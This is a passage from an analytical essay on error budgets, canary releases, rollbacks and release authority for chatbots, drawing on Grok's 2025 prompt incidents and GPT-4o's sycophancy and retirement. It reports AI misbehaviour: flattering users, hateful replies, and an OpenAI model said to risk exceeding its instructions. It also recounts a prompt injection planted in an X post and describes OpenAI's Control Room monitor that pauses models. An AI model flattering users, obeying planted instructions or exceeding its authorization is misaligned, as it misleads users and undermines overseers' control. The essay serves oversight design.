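A company could decide before the release to stop expanding the canary and call a person if the evidence reaches 20, and to end the canary automatically if it reaches 100. If it tests many indicators at once, it has to raise these thresholds. With ten indicators and a combined risk of 5%, for example, the evidence on any one indicator would have to reach 200 before the company called anyone.

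An automatic trigger that counts confirmed failures still depends on people to read the flagged replies, so it will not fire overnight if nobody is reviewing them. A trigger based on the judge model's flags alone would work around the clock but would need several times as many replies. The company could use the raw flags to stop a canary from growing and the confirmed count to decide whether to withdraw it.

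A person can also check things that the test does not measure, such as whether the anchors have moved, whether the old version fails in the same way, and whether a single topic or server accounts for the increase. Depending on the findings, a smaller response than a rollback may be enough. Xie lists recalibration, a switch to a fallback, an audit, human review and the suspension of one feature.

But a person can also hesitate or dismiss the alarm as noise, as Anthropic at first did with its users' complaints. To prevent this, a company could set a deadline for every alarm after a full release. The software would restore the old version unless someone gave a written reason within, say, two hours for keeping the new one.

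## What counts as a release: Grok's prompt changes in 2025

A company can compare a new version of its chatbot with the old one only if it knows the chatbot has changed. New model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are easy to notice. But each reply also depends on the system prompt, on retrieved content such as search results or other people's posts, and on the code that assembles the input and passes it to the model. A change to any of these can alter replies to every user within minutes, and a company that tests only new weights will not test that change.

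For an error budget, a release is best defined as any change a company makes to the weights, prompts, retrieval rules or surrounding code that can alter replies to users. A version is one combination of all four, so the same weights with a new prompt are a new version, and tests of the old one may no longer apply. Switching to another company's model is also a release. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said in October 2026 that his company's Grok Bot would start using models from Anthropic and others, which could change its behavior without any new Grok weights.

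Retrieved content needs separate treatment because outsiders write much of it and it changes every second. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, described a user who planted instructions in a post on the social network X. The instructions made Grok answer with a haiku whenever a question contained a certain made-up word. Security research that Willison described in 2024 had found similar weaknesses, but xAI, Grok's developer, closed the reports as "Informational".

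In August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk, and its account blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). An earlier IBTimes UK article traced the offensive messages to text in users' bios. Letting the chatbot read bios is a release, and any failures that follow should count against the budget, even though no company can review every post and bio before its chatbot reads them.

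### Three episodes

People on X can tag @grok in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Grok behaved badly in three episodes in 2025, and each time xAI (now SpaceXAI) blamed something other than the model's weights.

| | February | May 14 | July 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions for handling search results | The reply bot's prompt | Code that added old instructions to the prompt |
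| Who changed it | One employee | An unnamed employee | Unknown |
| Review | Not requested, or missed the problem | "Circumvented" | Unknown |
| First public warning | X users | A reporter | Apparently X users |
| Time live | Unknown | A few hours | 16 hours |
| Reversal | Instruction removed | Earlier prompt restored | Bot disabled, instructions deleted |

On February 23, less than a week after Grok 3's release, an X user posted an instruction from Grok's prompt for handling search results: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Latin Times, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. He also said that "the system is working as it should" because users could read the prompts (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former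 OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

Users caught the change, but only after it had reached them. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. xAI needed to make review compulsory if the employee bypassed everyone, or to improve its reviews if reviewers missed the change.

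In early March, Euronews (2025) confirmed that the instruction no longer affected Grok, which again named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. By mid-April, Grok had stopped naming Musk, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. A record of prompt edits alone would not have explained the shift.

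The May episode began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone edited the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok started bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or HBO's name changes. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behavior. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

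xAI then called the edit unauthorized. It did not identify the person responsible, disclose the wording or explain how the edit had got past review, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out. The wording that circulated came from Grok itself, and a chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong.

On May 15, Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. According to The Decoder, this may have been a side effect of the unauthorized edit, which reportedly encouraged skepticism of mainstream narratives. But the official prompt that xAI published that week had a similar instruction, which Newsday quotes as "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Restoring the approved prompt may therefore not have fully fixed the problem.

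### Sixteen hours in July

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the next few days, xAI changed Grok's public prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

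xAI did not blame the public prompt. In a statement that the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, it said that an update to other code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to what Grok received. xAI experimented with the instructions to find which ones mattered and identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and the third asked Grok to reflect the tone of the post. The combined effect, xAI said, was that Grok reinforced whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

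This explanation does not cover the antisemitic replies that people were already reporting by Sunday, July 6, the day before the update. In one, Grok repeated a conspiracy theory about Jewish executives in Hollywood, according to The Algemeiner's *Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. Something else must have caused those replies, perhaps the improvements Musk announced on July 4.

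Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole cause, since similar edits do not make other companies' models racist. Willison added that even if the prompt did trigger the behavior, this suggested a much looser approach to safety at xAI than at other developers. A later test by *The New York Times* shows that prompts have a large effect on Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that journalists asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates. By July 11, prompt changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. Praising Hitler is far more extreme than that shift, so the weights and the prompt may both have contributed. If so, a company would have to test each new prompt on the model that will receive it.

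### What happened to the promises of May

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The July episode tested all three promises less than two months later.

xAI may have kept its promise about review to the letter, because the July update changed code and not the prompt itself. Its statement describes extensive tests before a new model goes live on X, and refers more generally to standard tests before changes to the bot. It does not explain whether the July 7 update went through any of them.

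The monitoring was slow, whether or not the promised team was in place. xAI says it saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8, and it disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to notice the problem and another 3 to 9 hours to stop it. Users seem to have noticed first. That evening, Grok's account said xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

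With an error budget, xAI could have detected the problem much sooner. Suppose Grok posts 10,000 replies an hour and xAI tolerates one antisemitic reply in 100,000, which allows 72 in 30 days. If Grok posted 100 antisemitic replies an hour, the burn rate would be 1,000, meaning errors occur at 1,000 times the tolerated rate, and the budget would run out in 43 minutes. Grok's posts also repeated the phrase "every damn time", a known antisemitic meme, so a simple text search could have flagged many of them for a person to read.

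xAI could then have gone back to the version from the previous evening without knowing which sentence was at fault. But according to its statement, its investigation only "later determined" that the update was the cause. Its engineers may not have realized at first that anything had changed overnight.

xAI's promise to publish its prompts let outsiders see the "politically incorrect" edit. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the change more than seven hours before xAI disabled the bot. But Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. Separate code had added it, so even a complete and current copy of the prompt file would have left it out. Willison also criticized xAI for updating the public copy by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

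Later evidence conflicts on whether xAI kept publishing Grok's prompts in its repository. xAI published its next prompt fixes on July 15. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing the full prompts for Grok's products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. But in April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped by then or Willison did not count what it published. Outsiders cannot fully check whether the repository matches Grok's behavior, because they cannot see the final text that reaches the model.

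### One rule for every change

The three episodes suggest that a company should give a version number to every change that can alter behavior, have someone other than its author review it, and count any resulting failures against the error budget.

Version numbers are most useful if the company records one with every reply. With those records, engineers in July could have compared replies from before and after 11 p.m. and seen which change to undo. The company also needs to record the complete text that the model received, because the prompt file alone would not have shown the extra instructions.

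Deciding which changes need review is harder. The author of a code change may not realize that it affects the chatbot's behavior, and xAI described the July effect as unexpected. Software could assemble the model's input for a fixed set of requests before and after each change, and count the change as a release if the two texts differ. This check would probably have caught the July update before it went live, without a judge model. It would miss faults like Anthropic's, where the text was the same but some servers handled it wrongly, so a company using it would also have to compare a sample of replies.

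Short edits need review as much as long ones. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. But short edits can be quick to test. In May, Grok brought up South Africa in nearly every thread, so 20 ordinary questions would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The July fault would have been harder to find because it depended partly on what other people had written, so reviewers would have needed to test Grok on hostile threads, as xAI did when it checked its repair. Finding the February problem required asking about misinformation on X, and a reviewer who read the edit would have known to do that.

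If all changes count against one budget, a freeze must also cover all of them. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, one day after disabling the bot, as it had planned before the episode. It changed the prompt on July 11 and again on July 15, when it restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. Under Thurgood's example policy, a spent budget would have blocked the launch and every prompt change except urgent fixes.

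Grok 4 soon had problems too. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. It also looked up what Musk had said to answer some questions about its opinions.

Failures should count against the error budget even when users provoke them. In November 2025, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. A company that has kept the previous version can run the same prompts on it to see whether a rollback would help. If the answers are the same, it would not, but if they differ, a recent change probably made Grok easier to manipulate.

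This rule slows down ordinary work. eWeek reports that xAI updated Grok's prompts several times between Sunday, July 6, and Tuesday, July 8. A canary can take days or weeks to detect a rare failure, so a company could not always finish one before the next edit. The company could instead combine minor edits into one daily release, as long as it can still undo each edit separately.

### When the prompt edit is the fix

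Prompt edits are also one of the fastest ways to stop a chatbot from doing harm. In February, a few days before the misinformation instruction became public, users found that Grok named Donald Trump when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly added an instruction not to comment on such cases and promised a permanent fix later. OpenAI similarly edited GPT-4o's prompt before fully rolling back the model.

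A slow review could make such a fix much less useful. If a chatbot posts 100 hateful replies an hour, waiting 24 hours for approval allows 2,400 more. A company might therefore want to exempt safety fixes from review altogether.

But it would be hard to limit that exemption to real safety fixes. The employee who added the misinformation instruction reportedly also thought it would help. Both February edits kept Grok from giving an embarrassing answer about powerful people, and the people who made them could have called either one urgent.

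Hurried fixes can also be incomplete or too broad. One of xAI's July 15 edits was meant to stop Grok 4 from relying on web searches about its own identity, but xAI later had to add the words "even when asked". The death penalty instruction, taken literally, could have stopped Grok from answering a student's question about a court case.

A company can avoid most of the delay by requiring checks only for emergency changes that introduce something new. Engineers should be free to restore a reviewed version or turn off a feature without further approval. A newly written instruction should need a second person's approval and a short automated test. A second reader would probably have questioned an instruction that protected the company's owner by name. For the test, software can collect and grade 300 replies in minutes. If the grading is accurate and no reply fails, the failure rate on that kind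 of question is probably below 1%.

The emergency edit should still get a version number, and any harmful replies or needless refusals it causes should count against the budget. It should also expire after, say, 72 hours unless it passes a full review, so that temporary fixes do not become permanent by default. Restoring the old prompt could bring the original fault back, so if the review is not finished in time, the company should turn off the affected feature until it is.

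## What a rollback restores

The fifth premise behind a behavioral error budget is that a rollback restores a good state. But the earlier version of a chatbot may have serious faults of its own, and some effects of the bad release remain after the rollback. For example, changing the model does not help a user who has already stopped taking medication on the chatbot's advice.

### Five ways to respond

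A full rollback is only one possible response. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer could do about a model that proves dangerous after release: limit who can use it, how much, for what purposes or with which features, or shut it down. The paper covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Its list omits editing the system prompt and routing some conversations to another model, both common remedies for everyday misbehavior. It includes a return to an earlier model only as a fallback for users who would otherwise lose the service.

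| Response | Typical speed | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Minutes to hours | May change unrelated answers, and often works only partly | Delete the new text |
| Return to earlier weights | About a day for GPT-4o | Loses later improvements and safety fixes | Release the newer version again, if the company kept it |
| Routing some conversations to another model | Minutes, if that model is already running | Changes the chatbot's manner mid-conversation, and misses cases the software doesn't recognize | Turn off the routing rule |
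| Restricting a feature | Minutes, if a switch exists | Affects people who used the feature safely | Turn it back on, though some users may have left |
| Full suspension | Minutes | Everyone loses the service, and customers' own software may break | Restart, after showing that the fault is gone |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdown. To limit a model's capabilities, they propose feature restrictions. Among other things, a company can reduce how much text the model takes into account, or start a fresh session after a certain number of messages. These two restrictions might also help with harms that build up over long conversations.

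Companies have since used much of this list. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. Fifteen involved safety, regulation or the rules of a third party such as an app store. In these, companies withdrew a service, character or model five times, narrowed what people could discuss five times, and reduced how much they could use the chatbot twice. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, first limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day and later removed their open-ended chats. OpenAI began routing some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, especially those involving emotional distress, to its reasoning models, and some users complained that this interrupted established conversations.

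It is hard to tell from this list how often companies roll back, because Do and colleagues mostly looked for changes that had upset users, and a change that is rolled back quickly may upset few of them.

### What a sound rollback needs

To roll back a model, a company must have kept the earlier version and have evidence that it meets the current objective. OpenAI lacked that evidence in April 2025, when it restored a version of GPT-4o that was reportedly also sycophantic. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer shuts it down and does not restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model might do the same.

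Evidence about the old version has to be recent. A company that already keeps a few users on that version to track long-term harms will have recent evidence and will know that the version still runs.

Capacity can be a problem even then. Suppose the new model uses 90% of a company's computing power, and the old one needs a third more power per reply. Serving everyone with the old model would take 120% of what the company has, so the company could handle only 83% of the traffic. It would have to limit messages per user or move people back in stages. Contracts with business customers may also guarantee a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions into these contracts, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to put a dangerous model back into service.

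The old model must also work with everything that has changed around it. A prompt written to shorten a new model's replies might make the old model's replies too terse, and the old model may fail to call a tool correctly if engineers have since redesigned it. Stored memories are harder to deal with. If a sycophantic version recorded that a user's business plan was brilliant, the restored model will read that note in later conversations. Calacci's finding that a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies more affirming suggests that such notes could prolong some of the flattery. A company could label each memory with the version that wrote it, then set aside those from the faulty period until it has checked them.

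### Reverting the whole bundle

Song proposes a "release manifest" that records the exact versions of the model, prompts, tool definitions, rules and grading instructions that a company released together. In a rollback, the company restores everything in the manifest at once.

The main advantage of rolling back the model, prompt and tools together is that the company returns to a combination it has already tested. A company with four models, five prompts and three sets of tools has 60 possible combinations and may have tested only six. If it reverts the model alone, it may end up with one of the 54 it hasn't tested.

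To keep its security fixes in a rollback, the company needs to add each new fix to its retained bundles and retest the bundles each time. Song's manifest doesn't cover the chatbot's memories of its users. Restoring an old copy of those memories would erase what people had told the chatbot since then, including warnings about their health.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*, from Torment Nexus, quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

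OpenAI relented and brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Keeman and Keeman (2026) specify in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* that it returned for paying users. OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025). In January 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, which set off more protests, and scheduled the final shutdown for February 13.

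Restoring GPT-4o didn't satisfy everyone. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, quotes a user who wrote that ChatGPT "hasn't been the same" since the model's return. OpenAI may have changed the prompt or software around the model, or the user may have started looking for differences. Determining which would require a record of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software.

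*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the protests. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1,482 posts and found that users grieved for the model much as they would for a dead friend. Do and colleagues add that users cared whether they could choose to keep the old model. A company can offer that choice when it retires a model for commercial reasons, but not when it withdraws a model because the model is dangerous.

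### Distress after a model changes

Larger studies have since examined grief after a model change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article from Harvard University, describes one in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was the launch of GPT-5. In the other, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

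| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

These are shares of posts, not of people. Suppose the ChatGPT forum had 1,000 posts before the update, 200 of them negative. If the number of other posts stayed at 800, 194 extra negative posts would account for the whole rise to 33%, and a few dozen upset people could write that many. De Freitas also notes that the study measured language rather than diagnosing anyone, and that people on Reddit are more likely than others to be heavy users.

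Do and colleagues covered more events, following 19 of their 30 disruptions through 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. To account for wider changes in mood, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a disruption. Several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation.

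The average probably overstates the harm from an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues required existing evidence of a negative reaction to include an event, except when users had lost access completely. The two-week follow-up is also too short to show whether the distress lasted.

By this measure, withdrawing a version after three days should hurt much less than withdrawing one that people have relied on for a year, which is another reason to detect faults early. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, advance warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. A company can't give a week's notice of an urgent rollback, but it can tell users at launch that a new version is provisional. It can also let them export their conversations. In 22 of the 30 disruptions, the company offered no practical help of this kind.

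Distress at losing a version is a harm caused by withdrawing it, but it isn't evidence that the version was good for people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in De Freitas's data, signs of poor mental health and wishes to have the earlier chatbot back were both more common among users who wrote about it as an attachment partner. If flattery strengthens attachment, withdrawing the most flattering models will cause the most distress.

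### When the old version has a worse fault

Users who missed GPT-4o often called its successors cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this by running 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm five times each on three models. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
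| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.20 |

GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis but gave less safe advice, and both differences were statistically significant. The differences in empathy and in the overall score were not. When a 17-year-old described self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The study is small, no human experts checked the scores, and Michael Keeman's company owns the scoring tool. Still, these figures suggest that a rollback triggered by unsafe advice alone would have restored a model that was worse at recognizing a crisis.

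A rollback triggered by sycophancy could restore a version that breaks a different limit. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them involve a user in crisis. The old version flatters users in 4% of conversations and misses 12% of crises. The new one flatters users in 8% and misses 4%. The company's limits are 5% for flattery and 6% for missed crises, but only the flattery limit can trigger a rollback.

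In a canary release to 5% of users, the company would need about 550 graded conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in flattery. The canary would collect that many in about 16 minutes. Detecting the improvement in handling crises takes about 180 crisis conversations from each version, but the canary gets only 50 a day, so the company would wait more than three days. The rollback trigger would probably fire long before anyone knew that the old version handled crises worse.

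| Decision | Flattering conversations per day | Missed crises per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | 80,000 | 40 |
| Roll back | 40,000 | 120 |
| Roll back, but route recognized crises to the new version | About 40,400 | 56 |
| Limit | 50,000 | 60 |

The rollback prevents 40,000 flattering conversations a day and causes 80 more missed crises. A second trigger for missed crises doesn't resolve this tradeoff, because it would fire on the old version and send everyone back to the new one.

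Routing meets both limits if the software recognizes 80% of crises and wrongly diverts 1% of other conversations. But the crises it misses are probably the hardest to recognize. If the old version missed 25% of them instead of 12%, the total would be 82 a day, over the limit. The company would then do better to keep the new version, patch its prompt to reduce flattery, and check that the patch hadn't made it worse at recognizing crises.

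### What to settle before the release

A threshold has to come with a named version to restore. Before the release, the company should grade that version on every serious kind of failure. It should also decide what to do if neither that version nor the new one meets every limit. One workable rule is to keep the version that does better on the most serious failure and restrict whatever feature causes its other failures.

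Failures from the restored version should count against the same error budget as failures from the version it replaces. If a rollback reset the failure count, a team could erase a bad month by changing versions. Sharing the budget can keep releases frozen for a long time. Suppose the old version normally runs at a burn rate of 0.8, and a bad release runs at 9 for three days before the company withdraws it. Failures over the past 30 days then total 162% of the budget, and the total doesn't fall back to 100% until about 29 days after the rollback.

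During those 29 days, the old version in the crisis example would miss about 2,300 more crises than the new one. If the freeze exempted only fixes for the fault that caused the rollback, engineers could not do anything about those additional misses. The exemption should also cover fixes for serious faults in the restored version.

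## Who can halt or revert a release

The sixth premise behind a behavioral error budget is that someone with the authority to act on the threshold will do so. In April 2025, OpenAI's hands-on testers could report that a new version of GPT-4o felt wrong but could not stop its release.

### Four powers

Companies often treat authority over a release as one thing and give it to a senior manager, who may be asleep when the alarm goes off. It is more useful to separate four powers:

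| Power | What it allows | Who usually holds it in a reliability team |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Making other people look at a problem | Anyone, including the monitoring software |
| Pausing a rollout | Keeping a new version from reaching more users | The on-call engineer, or software |
| Ordering a rollback | Returning users to an earlier version | The on-call engineer or the incident leader |
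| Approving resumption | Continuing the rollout or releasing the version again | The service's owners, once engineers have fixed the fault |

The on-call engineer is whoever is on duty to answer alerts. In Google's system for managing incidents, one person takes charge as incident commander and assigns the other jobs, such as making the repair or keeping managers informed. The commander may be junior to some of the people they direct, and the role ends with the incident.

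Reverting needs less permission than releasing because a mistaken rollback usually does less harm than a mistaken release. Rolling back a web server gives users the version that worked last week, and if the alarm was false, the team can release the new version again a few hours later. A mistaken release exposes users to faults that nobody has seen yet. Requiring a director's approval for every rollback would also prolong outages, because engineers would have to explain the problem to the director before they could revert.

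The difference is smaller for chatbots, since the restored version may handle crises worse or upset people who liked the new one. A company can still let the on-call engineer order a rollback if someone has compared the two versions in advance. In the simplest arrangement, the person who approves a release approves its reversal at the same time, naming the version to restore and the conditions for restoring it. The engineer then only has to decide whether those conditions hold.

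Resuming a release should require more approval than halting or reverting it, and the team that built the release should not be able to give that approval alone. Otherwise a pause may last only until someone gets the product manager to lift it. Thurgood's example policy reduces this risk by making resumption depend on whether the service meets its objective.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

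OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a designee. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to people above the product teams, but it can't stop a release itself. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair and can decide without it. The chief executive is responsible for both ChatGPT's commercial success and its safety.

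The framework covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A covered risk must be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions, so the framework is poorly suited to flattery that distorts someone's judgment over several months. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so it probably would not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI addresses persuasion and emotional well-being through other policies and research.

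*OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to explain how it complies with new laws, deals more with models already in use. It describes an incident response plan that covers many types of safety incident, which might include severe sycophancy. Employees, users, regulators, reporters and monitoring software can raise an alarm. Response teams then investigate and contain the problem. The framework does not specify who can order a rollback, or whether an engineer on duty could do so alone.

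OpenAI has more specific rules for security. For models with dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* requires staff to be on call around the clock for security incidents. It also requires procedures for reverting changes to systems, and approval from more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. A company could use much the same arrangements for bad model behavior. However, the 2025 revision gave safety drills less priority and continuous testing of safeguards more. A drill is the easiest way to find out whether the people on duty can carry out a rollback outside working hours.

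Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, which covers catastrophic risk. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

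Anthropic gives the most detail about how employees can raise an alarm. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can take a report to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board on reports every quarter. But the policy concerns dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems," so an employee who thought Claude had become too flattering would have no breach to report.

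Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. That leaves open whether an engineer could decide to pause on the company's behalf.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Employees, users, outsiders and monitoring software | Employees, anonymously if they wish |
| Stopping a release beforehand | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
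| Ordering a rollback | Response teams contain incidents, but no named person has this power | No procedure in the policy's governance section |
| Approving resumption after a rollback | No separate rule | No separate rule |

Except for OpenAI's broader incident plan, these rules are for severe risks. Both companies may have internal instructions for everyday failures, and both have reversed faulty changes. But a user cannot learn from these documents who would decide to reverse a change.

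Google DeepMind and xAI have also focused their published frameworks on severe risks, not on problems such as a chatbot flattering people. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allows the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a corporate governance body accepts the case for its safety, and the bodies it names are internal councils. xAI's August 2025 framework provides for "risk owners" and for temporarily shutting down a system that would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

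### Boards and safety committees

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company addressed their safety concerns. The committee oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI's update on voluntary commitments (2025). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can demand information and review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

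The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so it is outside the product teams' chain of command. Its remit also seems broader than the *Preparedness Framework*. In November 2025, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its concerns included the effects of chatbots on mental health. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

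Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behavior. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

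This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that has become more capable. Beaumont does not report who made the decision or what the criterion was, so it is unclear whether the model failed a fixed threshold or someone made a judgment. The decision was also easier than the one about GPT-4o, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, while many people enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

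OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability as reasons.

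OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A similar rule would suit a chatbot that a company has withdrawn for flattery. The team that wants to release it again would have to explain what caused the flattery, show that the new version is within the limit, and answer the objections of whoever withdrew it.

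The people meant to use these powers can also change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August. The new version could settle who may withdraw a model after release.

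### The means to stop a model

Authority to stop a model is of little use without a quick way to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a model in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Monitoring software checks the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can alert someone or pause the job automatically. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitor sends Control Room the job's identification number, and the software running the model rejects the job's next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions, which OpenAI is trying to update faster.

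If Control Room breaks or someone tampers with it, the models it controls stop by default. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and delays an experiment. If ChatGPT worked the same way, a fault in the control system could cut off hundreds of millions of people, including some in the middle of a crisis. For a public chatbot, a safer default would be to stop further rollout and keep serving the last version that passed its checks.

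Stopping a model is also simpler than replacing it, which took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public models run on a more centralized system, which already has its own ways to withdraw a model and respond to emergencies. A company should test its own procedures regularly and record how long a full rollback takes, so the engineer on duty knows whether to expect minutes or a day.

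### Regulators and courts

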